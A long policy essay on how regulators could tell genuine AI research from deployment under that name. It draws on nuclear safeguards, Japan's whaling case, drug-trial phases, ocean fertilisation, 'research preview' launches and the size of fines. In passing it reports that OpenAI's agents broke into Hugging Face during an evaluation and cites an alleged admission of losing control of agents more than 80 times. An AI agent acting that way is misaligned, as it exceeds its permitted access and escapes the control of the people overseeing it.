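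The main problem was that nuclear power and nuclear weapons require many of the same steps. If governments could mine uranium and run reactors, only their good faith and the inspectors would prevent them from building a weapon. The report doubted that inspectors could cope, because they would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting to look for new processes. It estimated that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and it expected talented scientists to refuse such dull work. Rivalry would make the problem worse, because each country would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

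Instead, the committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and conduct research on explosives. Countries could still do other research and run the safer reactors, under licence.

The plan's advantage was that inspectors would no longer have to judge purpose or wait for evidence of misuse. If the authority alone could legally mine uranium, any other mine would be a "red light" as soon as it opened, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put it. The plan still needed a boundary between dangerous and safe work. The report admitted that this boundary "is not sharp" and might move in either direction, so the authority would have to keep reviewing it.

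The United States proposed a modified version at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Countries later adopted an arrangement much closer to the plan the committee had considered hopeless.

#### Peaceful use and India's explosion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including research.

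India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1950s Canada had agreed to give it a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat, so India's 40-megawatt reactor could make about 8 kilograms in 200 days at full power. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from this reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

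The label had some basis, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging canals and similar projects. Canada and the United States thought India had broken its word, but the agreements were worded loosely enough for India to argue that it had not.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can't use this argument, because their promise covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, whatever the devices are for. After 1974 the main exporters also formed a group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Both approaches suit AI better than a rule based on motives would. For instance, a law could forbid anyone outside a company to use its model, whether or not the use counts as research.

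#### How the IAEA counts

The IAEA mainly checks that nuclear material is still where it should be. Its accounting works like a shop's stocktake:

Missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The IAEA concentrates on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. An IAEA table on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to notice the loss of that much material before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

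These thresholds are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did too, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to cut the thresholds by a factor of about eight, which would lower the one for plutonium to 1 kilogram.

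Nuclear material in large plants is hard to measure accurately enough even for the present threshold. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the typical error in the yearly balance is 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.65 × 80, or 132 kilograms. A real loss would have to be twice that, 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent balances at such plants.

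Accounting for nuclear material can still expose a false declaration. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. It refused to let inspectors visit two waste sites that might have settled the matter. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but other governments were unable to make North Korea stop.

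#### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades when its army invaded Kuwait in 1990. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

Inspectors can miss old techniques as well as the new inventions that worried the Acheson–Lilienthal committee. One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so hardly anyone was looking for it, and Iraq escaped notice.

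The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991 they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. They also learned that Iraq had planned to take uranium from its declared reactor fuel, in the hope of making a bomb before the next inspection.

In response, the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The aim is to find nuclear work that a country has not declared.

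The protocol is voluntary. In 2024, it was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with full safeguards agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency was confident that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. So more than 25 years after the reform, the agency couldn't rule out a secret nuclear programme like Iraq's in most countries.

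Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. It's hard to say how much inspections contributed, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

### Chips, weights and the limits of accounting

The nuclear and chemical treaties share several features that the biological one lacks. AI has some of them:

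| Feature | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce material to measure | Listed chemicals | No, because samples grow | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, but not weights |
| Declared sites | Compulsory | Members promise yearly reports, but the treaty doesn't require them | Compulsory | Large data centres are easy to find, but no treaty requires governments to declare them |
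| Intrusive access | Routine inspections, with challenge inspections available | No | Routine inspections, and wider access under the Additional Protocol | Mostly by agreement with the company |
| Few legitimate large users | Yes, for Schedule 1 | No | Yes | Few frontier developers, but many users of chips |

We can't tell from three treaties which feature matters most, because the features tend to occur together. The weapons also differ in how much governments want them. Chemical weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped army, so most countries gave up little by renouncing them. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars to its owner, and a government may think its security depends on having one. An AI treaty as good as the chemical weapons treaty would probably face much more cheating.

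Chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while plutonium in a processing plant may be dissolved in acid or stuck to the inside of a pipe. An inspector who counts 50,000 chips in January and 49,800 in June knows that 200 are missing. Nearly all advanced chips also come from a few companies.

But the amount that matters depends on what the rule forbids. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training. About 29,000 of these would be needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If inference is a quarter as efficient, and each agent needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, as in the earlier example of a research cluster, one chip can run five agents. The "significant quantity" would then be:

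| Forbidden activity | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Training a frontier model in 100 days | 29,000 |
| Running 1,000 agents with a finished model | 200 |

A few hundred untracked chips would be too few for secret training, but 290 chips, 1 per cent of the number needed for training, could secretly run about 1,450 agents. Chip accounting is therefore far better suited to enforcing a limit on training than a limit on release.

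A more basic difference is that locating every chip doesn't show how the chips are being used. An inspector who finds all the plutonium in its locked store knows that none of it is in a bomb, which is what the treaty requires inspectors to establish. But a chip can run a forbidden service while sitting in its declared rack with its seal unbroken, so the inspector also has to find out what it is doing. Monitoring computation can only partly show this.

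Material accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights. The stocktake equation works because material taken from a site is no longer there. If a thief copies a model, the developer still has its own copy, so the missing amount is zero. In this respect weights are more like a culture of bacteria than a stock of plutonium, although a culture takes time to grow. Inspectors could log every access to the computers that hold the weights, but they would be checking people's behaviour, with no physical stock to confirm the result afterwards.

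The 1946 approach of making possession alone illegal could still help with hidden clusters. Some draft AI treaties would require large groups of chips to be in registered data centres, so an inspector who found an unregistered cluster wouldn't have to prove what it was for. The requirement wouldn't settle whether a registered company was doing research or deployment. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee's plan would have avoided that question by transferring dangerous plants from national to international ownership. For AI, that would mean an international body running the largest clusters.

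Frontier AI most resembles Schedule 1 chemicals in having few organisations to inspect. AI inspectors wouldn't face the OPCW's problem of choosing 200 industrial inspections for 2025 from thousands of chemical plants. But Schedule 1 works partly because its few users need so little. A gas-mask laboratory that asked for a tonne of sarin would arouse suspicion. An AI laboratory can honestly say that its research needs tens of thousands of chips, and a request for more would look like ambition, so an inspector couldn't tell from the quantity alone that anything was wrong.

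## How can real research be told from deployment under that name?

Regulators in other fields have often had to decide whether an activity was really research. They have mostly relied on four tests: what the work is for, how much of it there is, how many outsiders are exposed to it, and whether independent experts have reviewed the study's design. Each test has a good precedent, but each has failed or could fail in a predictable way.

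### Purpose: Japan's whaling permits

The whaling treaty of 1946 lets a government give its citizens special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many whales they may kill, and the treaty's other limits don't apply to these whales. The permits became much more important after 1982, when the treaty's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan dropped its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, the following season. Over 18 years, its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales. The treaty allows the sale of meat from research whales, and the proceeds helped fund the work.

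In 2005 Japan launched a successor, JARPA II, which roughly doubled the yearly target to 850 minke whales and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010 at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court held that a government's own belief that its permits serve science can't settle whether they do.

Australia argued that real science has achievable aims, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The judges didn't accept this as a legal definition or offer one of their own. They agreed that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research. But they required the killing to be "for purposes of" that research, which meant the programme's design and implementation had to be reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

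This standard is objective, because it doesn't depend on what officials privately wanted. A government may have other motives, such as income from meat, as long as the research aims alone justify the size of the programme. The judges looked at several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Choice of methods | No sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could reduce the killing |
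| Sample sizes | A much larger target than JARPA's, although the two programmes' aims overlapped considerably |
| Planned and actual catch | 853 minke whales in the first season but 103 in 2012–13, and 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons |
| Timetable | No end date |
| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers after about 3,600 minke whales, neither related to the programme's aims |
| Cooperation | Less work with other research institutions than they expected |

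The gap between the planned and actual catch was especially damaging to Japan's case. Japan said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catch, which made it hard to explain why it needed a target of 850. The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits didn't qualify as research permits. They ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II.

Japan obeyed the order, and its ships killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In October 2015 it changed the terms on which it accepts the court's authority, so that other countries could no longer sue it there over whaling. It then started a new research programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. In 2019 Japan left the treaty, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

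The judges' standard would suit AI better than the EU AI Act's requirement that science be the "sole purpose", because nearly all research at an AI company has some commercial motive. A regulator could accept that motive and ask whether the stated research needs this much use of the model. But the judges ruled more than eight years after JARPA II began and relied on years of catch figures, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A developer could also do what Japan did with NEWREP-A and submit a smaller, better-documented version of the same activity.

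### Quantity: how much does the study need?

The best precedent is the chemical weapons treaty's 100-gram limit for laboratories, which an inspector can apply without knowing anything about a scientist's intentions.

A fixed limit on computation would work much less well for AI, since honest research can use an enormous amount and the measurements don't show who benefits. The regulator could instead compare the number of people using a model with the number the study needs. Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding model makes its engineers more productive. It gives the model to one group and compares them with a group that doesn't have it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the company needs roughly:

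People in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small. Detecting it would take about 800 people, 400 in each group.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the question. If it claimed to be looking for a difference of 0.08, it would need 2,500 people in each group, which would justify a trial of 5,000 engineers. A reviewer would have to ask why such a small effect mattered.

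### Exposure: how drug trials grow

American drug regulators limit how many people a new drug can reach before they approve it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. A company therefore can't give patients an unapproved drug and avoid the rules by saying that it isn't doing research. It must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first human trial, and access then widens in phases:

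| Phase | Usual number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the common short-term risks? |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |

The phases can overlap, but each should provide the evidence for designing the next. A first trial with 50,000 people would attract attention whatever the company said about its purpose.

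The rules also make it hard to profit from a trial. A company may publish its scientific findings, but it may not promote the drug as safe or effective, test-market it or distribute it commercially. It also may not unduly prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval. The company needs the FDA's written permission to charge participants for the drug, and it must show that the drug is so expensive to supply that the trial couldn't happen without charging. It can recover only its direct costs, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation.

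These limits don't stop every disguised sales campaign. In 1999, Merck ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale that year, with about 600 doctors and 5,500 patients. Internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits showed that Merck's marketing staff had designed the trial to get doctors used to prescribing the drug. The number of patients was normal for a late trial, so a regulator who checked only that number would not have noticed a problem.

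AI poses a bigger problem for this test, because a model can harm people who never use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when they had no outside users. A count of outside users also misses internal deployment, even if thousands of employees rely on the model.

### Independent review: iron in the Pacific

Ocean fertilisation means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that more plankton grow. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some companies have hoped to sell carbon credits for this. In 2008, the members of two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and the London Protocol, agreed to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. They decided to treat any deployment as dumping, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025).

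In 2010 the members adopted a procedure for telling the two apart. Under IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)*, published by the UN's shipping agency, a proposal must meet four conditions before anyone assesses its environmental risks:

- It is designed to add to scientific knowledge, and explains why other methods couldn't reasonably do the same.
- Economic interests don't influence the design, and nobody profits directly from the experiment.
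- Other scientists review it, and the results of the review are public if the proposal succeeds.
- The researchers commit to publishing their results.

Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, approval should cover only a defined region and period. The framework also has no size threshold, so researchers can't avoid review by keeping an experiment small. Reviewers can ask for changes before the work begins, which is a big advantage over the whaling case.

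However, the reviewers can only assess what they receive. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company financed by the village of Old Massett in western Canada, put roughly 110 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific from a fishing boat. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* reports that the company wanted to restore salmon stocks and gather ocean data. The company also planned to sell carbon credits, according to the Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization*.

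The company called the project lawful research. According to CityNews 1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012), Canada's environment ministry said it had warned the company that the ban exempted only legitimate research. The ministry also said it had never received an application.

The project had some features of real research. The team used more than 20 ocean-going robots and collected more than 10,000 water samples. But earlier experiments had used about one tonne of iron, according to The Conversation's *Mixing iron into the north Pacific stirs geo-engineering controversy*. This project used far more, even though only part of the 110 tonnes was iron. Years later the company, by then inactive, listed no peer-reviewed papers about the experiment on its website. A reviewer in 2011 would probably have asked about the project's size, the carbon credits and the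 plan for publication.

Canada's investigation had not led to charges when the Observer wrote about it. The London treaties' members issued a statement of concern and in 2013 adopted an amendment that would make the research rule legally binding. By 2025 only nine countries had accepted the amendment and it was not in force, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. The company may have harmed other scientists most. Victor Smetacek, a marine biologist who had worked on an earlier experiment, told Scientific American that the episode would make legitimate experiments harder.

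### ChatGPT, the "research preview"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a "research preview" and a "research release" (OpenAI, 2022). The company made it free, said it wanted feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and held a contest for useful feedback with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services.

ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to estimates from the bank UBS cited in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). That is more than 10,000 times the size of a drug trial with 5,000 participants. About nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription. Hu (2023) reports in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that analysts expected the launch to give OpenAI a lead over its competitors and thought users' feedback had been valuable for training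 the model.

OpenAI didn't need a research exemption to launch ChatGPT, so it had no legal reason to disguise a product as research. The research aim also seems to have been genuine. But the same announcement described the launch as part of the company's "iterative deployment", and calling the model a "preview" didn't limit who could use it or for how long. If a future law exempted research without defining it, a company could call almost any free launch a research preview.

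Google later used a similar label while under a voluntary commitment to publish information about its models' safety. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google published a six-page description of the model and its testing about three weeks later. A Google manager said that experimental launches were limited and meant to collect feedback, although the company had already offered the model to all its free users.

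In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 63 British parliamentarians argued that the label didn't remove Google's obligations, and asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed. Google said it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model rigorously. The parliamentarians' definition would work well for public previews, but not for restricted release or internal deployment.

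### Three cases

A developer might describe each of these three projects as research. In the first, eight researchers spend six months on an interpretability study, trying to work out how a frontier model computes its answers. In the second, 5,000 employees use a coding model every day, and the company says it is studying their productivity. In the third, the company opens a free preview to the public to find out how the model fails.

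| Test | Interpretability study | Coding model for 5,000 staff | Free public preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific question that the work could answer | A real question, but one that doesn't require everyone to have the model | A real need for feedback, but not for unlimited access |
| Quantity | Easy to compare with similar studies | About six times what a trial of a small effect needs | No upper limit |
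| Exposure | No outsiders | No outside users, though customers may receive the code | Anyone |
| Review | Reviewers could approve a fixed plan | Reviewers would ask for a comparison group and an end date | Reviewers would ask for a limited number of testers |
| Likely verdict | Research | Mostly internal deployment | General release |

The interpretability study is easy to approve, even if the company later uses the findings to improve a product. Approval would be harder if university researchers did the work, because they might need the weights, and giving them the weights would be a release.

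The coding model is the hardest case, because a regulator who counted outside users would find nothing wrong. The whaling standard is much more useful. Under it, the company can use the code its engineers produce, like the meat from research whaling, but can't expand the study to get more. A regulator could approve a three-month trial with 800 engineers and treat everyone else's use as internal deployment. That distinction would matter only under the strongest version of the rule, since the weaker versions allow internal deployment.

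For the public preview, the regulator can estimate how much testing the stated aim requires. Suppose the developer wants to find a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. It has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one in 300,000 conversations. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, so even at one conversation each, it would have reached 300,000 in just over half an hour. A developer could reply that some failures are much rarer, or appear only when many different people try new ways to misuse a model. That is a good reason to widen access in stages, but not to start with the whole public.

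### What a research permit could look like

These precedents suggest a permit with five terms:

- a cap on outside users, which the regulator raises only after seeing results from the previous stage
- no charging, except to recover approved direct costs
- a log of internal use that records who used the model and for which study
- an end date, with a new review before any extension
- outside review of the study's design before work begins

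A developer could get around the cap on users by giving access to one partner that passes the model's answers to a million customers, so the cap would have to include everyone who regularly receives the model's output, not just account holders. The developer could also put contractors on the payroll just so that they counted as staff. For academics, the cap could be too strict in harmless cases. A psychologist might recruit 2,000 online volunteers to talk to a model for ten minutes each, which is far more people than an early drug trial but only about 333 hours of use. To allow for such studies, the regulator could count hours as well as people. No cap is compatible with open-weight release, so a university that wanted others to check its model would have to send the weights to named laboratories.

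The ban on charging would be fairly easy to check but would leave other ways to benefit. A company could sell consulting and include the model at no extra cost, or offer the model for free to gain feedback and publicity, then start charging once the permit ended. A ban on promotion and test marketing, like the one for experimental drugs, would prevent some of this. The ban on charging would also be harder on a start-up with only one model than on a large developer, which could pay for a long trial with income from older models. Universities could recover the cost of computing, but for a small project an accountant's certificate might cost more than the university got back.

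Counting outside users misses internal use, which logs could record. Staff could still label ordinary work "evaluation" or use an unlogged copy of the model. An auditor could check for this by reading a random sample of sessions and comparing the logs with the computation used. Storing the logs would cost very little, but a small laboratory would have to set up and maintain the system. A student who modifies a model on a university computer has no compliance team to do this. The university's computing centre could keep the logs for all its research groups, which would spread the cost.

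A developer could easily avoid an end date by renaming the model or the study and applying again, unless a new permit depended on earlier results. Japan started JARPA II before the whaling commission's scientists had finished their final review of JARPA. A regulator could prevent this by refusing a new permit until reviewers had seen the results of the research done under the old one. Short permits would be a nuisance for universities. A four-year doctoral project would need four annual permits, and the student might lose access to the model halfway through. Low-risk studies with few users could reasonably have longer permits.

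Developers could weaken outside review by choosing lenient reviewers or stating vague aims, so the regulator should appoint the reviewers and require aims specific enough that a study could fail to achieve them. Review wouldn't catch a developer that never applied for a permit, like the company in Old Massett, so using a covered model without one would have to be an offence in itself. The London framework's duty to publish would also need changing for AI, since some results could help others build dangerous systems. Researchers could report those results to the regulator in confidence.

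Review would probably burden small laboratories the most. A $5,000 fee would be trivial for a frontier developer, but it is several times the €600 to €800 that Connor Leahy spent copying GPT-2. Two months of waiting could also use up much of a short research grant. The regulator could scale its fees to the applicant's budget and require permits only for models near the frontier, which would exempt most academic work. This threshold would need regular updating, or it would gradually cover models that students could afford to train.

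Drug rules also let a researcher who wants to use a company's experimental drug rely on the technical information in the company's application, if the company agrees. Similarly, a university could study a frontier model under the developer's permit and submit only its own research plan. But the developer could refuse permission to a researcher who seemed likely to criticise the model, so the regulator would also need the power to approve access over the developer's objection.

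## Would companies and governments comply?

Breaking a rule is profitable when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Some current legal penalties are tiny compared with what the largest AI companies could earn by breaking the rules.

### What a fine costs a frontier developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. The Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a legislative analysis, but even $10 million would be only 78 minutes of revenue.

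Revenue overstates what a company gains from a breach, because sales have costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15 per cent, or roughly $28 million in profit a day. A breach that raised this profit by a tenth would still earn back the maximum California fine in about nine hours. The state could try to count a long breach as many violations, but the law has no rule for counting them.

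Other penalties are larger or work differently:

| Penalty | Maximum | Equivalent for Anthropic, at third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | $1 million a day | 0.5 per cent of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 8 days of revenue, if turnover was $50 billion |
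| Taking a model off the market | All sales of that model | Half of each day's revenue, if the model brings in half the company's sales |

The daily fine in the American draft, which Roll Call described in June, would be small enough that a company making $28 million a day could pay it indefinitely.

The EU's maximum fine, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, rises with a company's revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the year would be about $50 billion, and the largest possible fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. Basing the maximum on the previous year's revenue favours companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's 2025 revenue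 was probably between $4 billion and $7 billion, judging by the growth in its quarterly figures, so a fine imposed in 2026 could have cost it little more than one day's current sales.

Whether the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter Anthropic depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a breach is worth six weeks of the company's profit, or about $1.16 billion. If regulators are 90 per cent likely to prove it, a fine of $1.3 billion would make the breach unprofitable on average, and EU law allows that. If they are only 10 per cent likely to prove it, the fine has to exceed $11.6 billion, or 23 per cent of turnover. The EU's maximum might therefore deter a general release, which is hard to hide, but it probably wouldn't deter secret internal deployment of the same value.

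Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman publicly raised this possibility in September. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, 16 days off the market would cost the company about $1.5 billion in sales. But the fine for ignoring the request has the same 3 per cent limit, so a company that expected to lose more by withdrawing the model might prefer to pay the fine. Withdrawal also can't affect a model that was never on the market.

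Lawmakers could make executives personally liable as well. A prison sentence like He Jiankui's doesn't become easier to bear as the company's revenue grows.

#### Enforcement so far

Regulators have only begun to use these powers. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins could open in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

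In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's new AI safety law, by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. Whoever is right, a fine of a few million dollars would give OpenAI little reason to delay such an important launch.

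California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, using older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks for court orders as well as money. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so misleading a million customers could cost a company $2.5 billion.

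The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, even a state with the legal power to demand evidence has struggled to find out what happened inside a laboratory, which lowers the chance of a penalty.

### What a long ban would do to funding

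Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. It has also committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone. The company is counting on a great deal of growth, so both it and its suppliers have a strong reason to want it to keep selling.

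Anthropic could survive a short ban. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover its operating expenses for about two years. That estimate is rough because a company with no customers would save the cost of serving them, but its lenders might withdraw their credit and it would still have to pay its computing bills.

A ban on new models alone would be easier for a company to accept, because it could keep selling its old ones, though these would lose value if competitors elsewhere offered better ones. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

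If the ban lasted for years, developers would have to find other income. They could earn it by using an unreleased model to design drugs, write software or trade shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its business plan is already based on AI that improves AI. A release ban would make this plan more attractive, and a company that sells models to software firms might start competing with them.

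Private investors might fund some research at companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a small laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. That amount would have covered only about 16 days of Anthropic's operating expenses.

Governments could also take over the funding. Anthropic alone spends at a rate of about $70 billion a year, while NIH's entire budget is about $48 billion. A government that paid this much would gain the kind of power over AI developers that NIH has over biology laboratories. But it would also want something in return, possibly military systems, and officials may be reluctant to punish a project their own government depends on.

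A long ban would also weaken some of the fines meant to enforce it. The EU's maximum fine would shrink with the company's turnover until it reached the €15 million floor, which is about two hours of Anthropic's current spending. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that stopped selling would eventually be exempt. Lawmakers who wanted a ban to last would do better to base fines on what a developer spends or how much computation it uses.

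### Gradual release or withholding?

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said a gradual transition to very capable AI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand it and adapt. Developers also learn things from release that their own tests miss. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI still favoured this approach but said that if a model became too risky, the company might limit it to trusted users or release the model's outputs instead of the model. It has since done both, offering models to selected partners first and publishing an internal model's work on four-dimensional spheres.

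The founders of Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which they said would protect its research from commercial pressure. In November 2025, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this plan might change, partly because it was valuable for people to see powerful AI in use. He added that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

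Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. Ending its current pause on general release depends on better filters against misuse, so the pause isn't a policy of permanent withholding. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, but Anthropic delayed a training run on its own a month later.

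The main worry about withholding models is that capabilities could build up unseen and then arrive all at once. If a developer finishes a new model every four months and a release ban lasts two years, the public misses five models and then gets the sixth. Schools, courts and security teams would have to cope with two years of progress in a few weeks. A theft could cause the same jump without warning.

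Supporters of withholding a model reply that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. This is a good argument when the defenders can use the model. Suppose it can find 10,000 serious flaws in common software, and the people who maintain that software can fix 200 a week with its help. They will have fixed 2,600 flaws if attackers get a similar model after 13 weeks, and 5,600 if attackers get one after 28 weeks. Under a strict ban on all release, the maintainers wouldn't have the model and might fix very few.

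For cybersecurity, giving defenders early access seems better than either immediate general release or complete secrecy. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview. It is less clear who the defenders would be for job losses or political manipulation, and society may only learn to handle those through wider use.

### If only some developers hold back

The two delays in this example are close to current estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI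 found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

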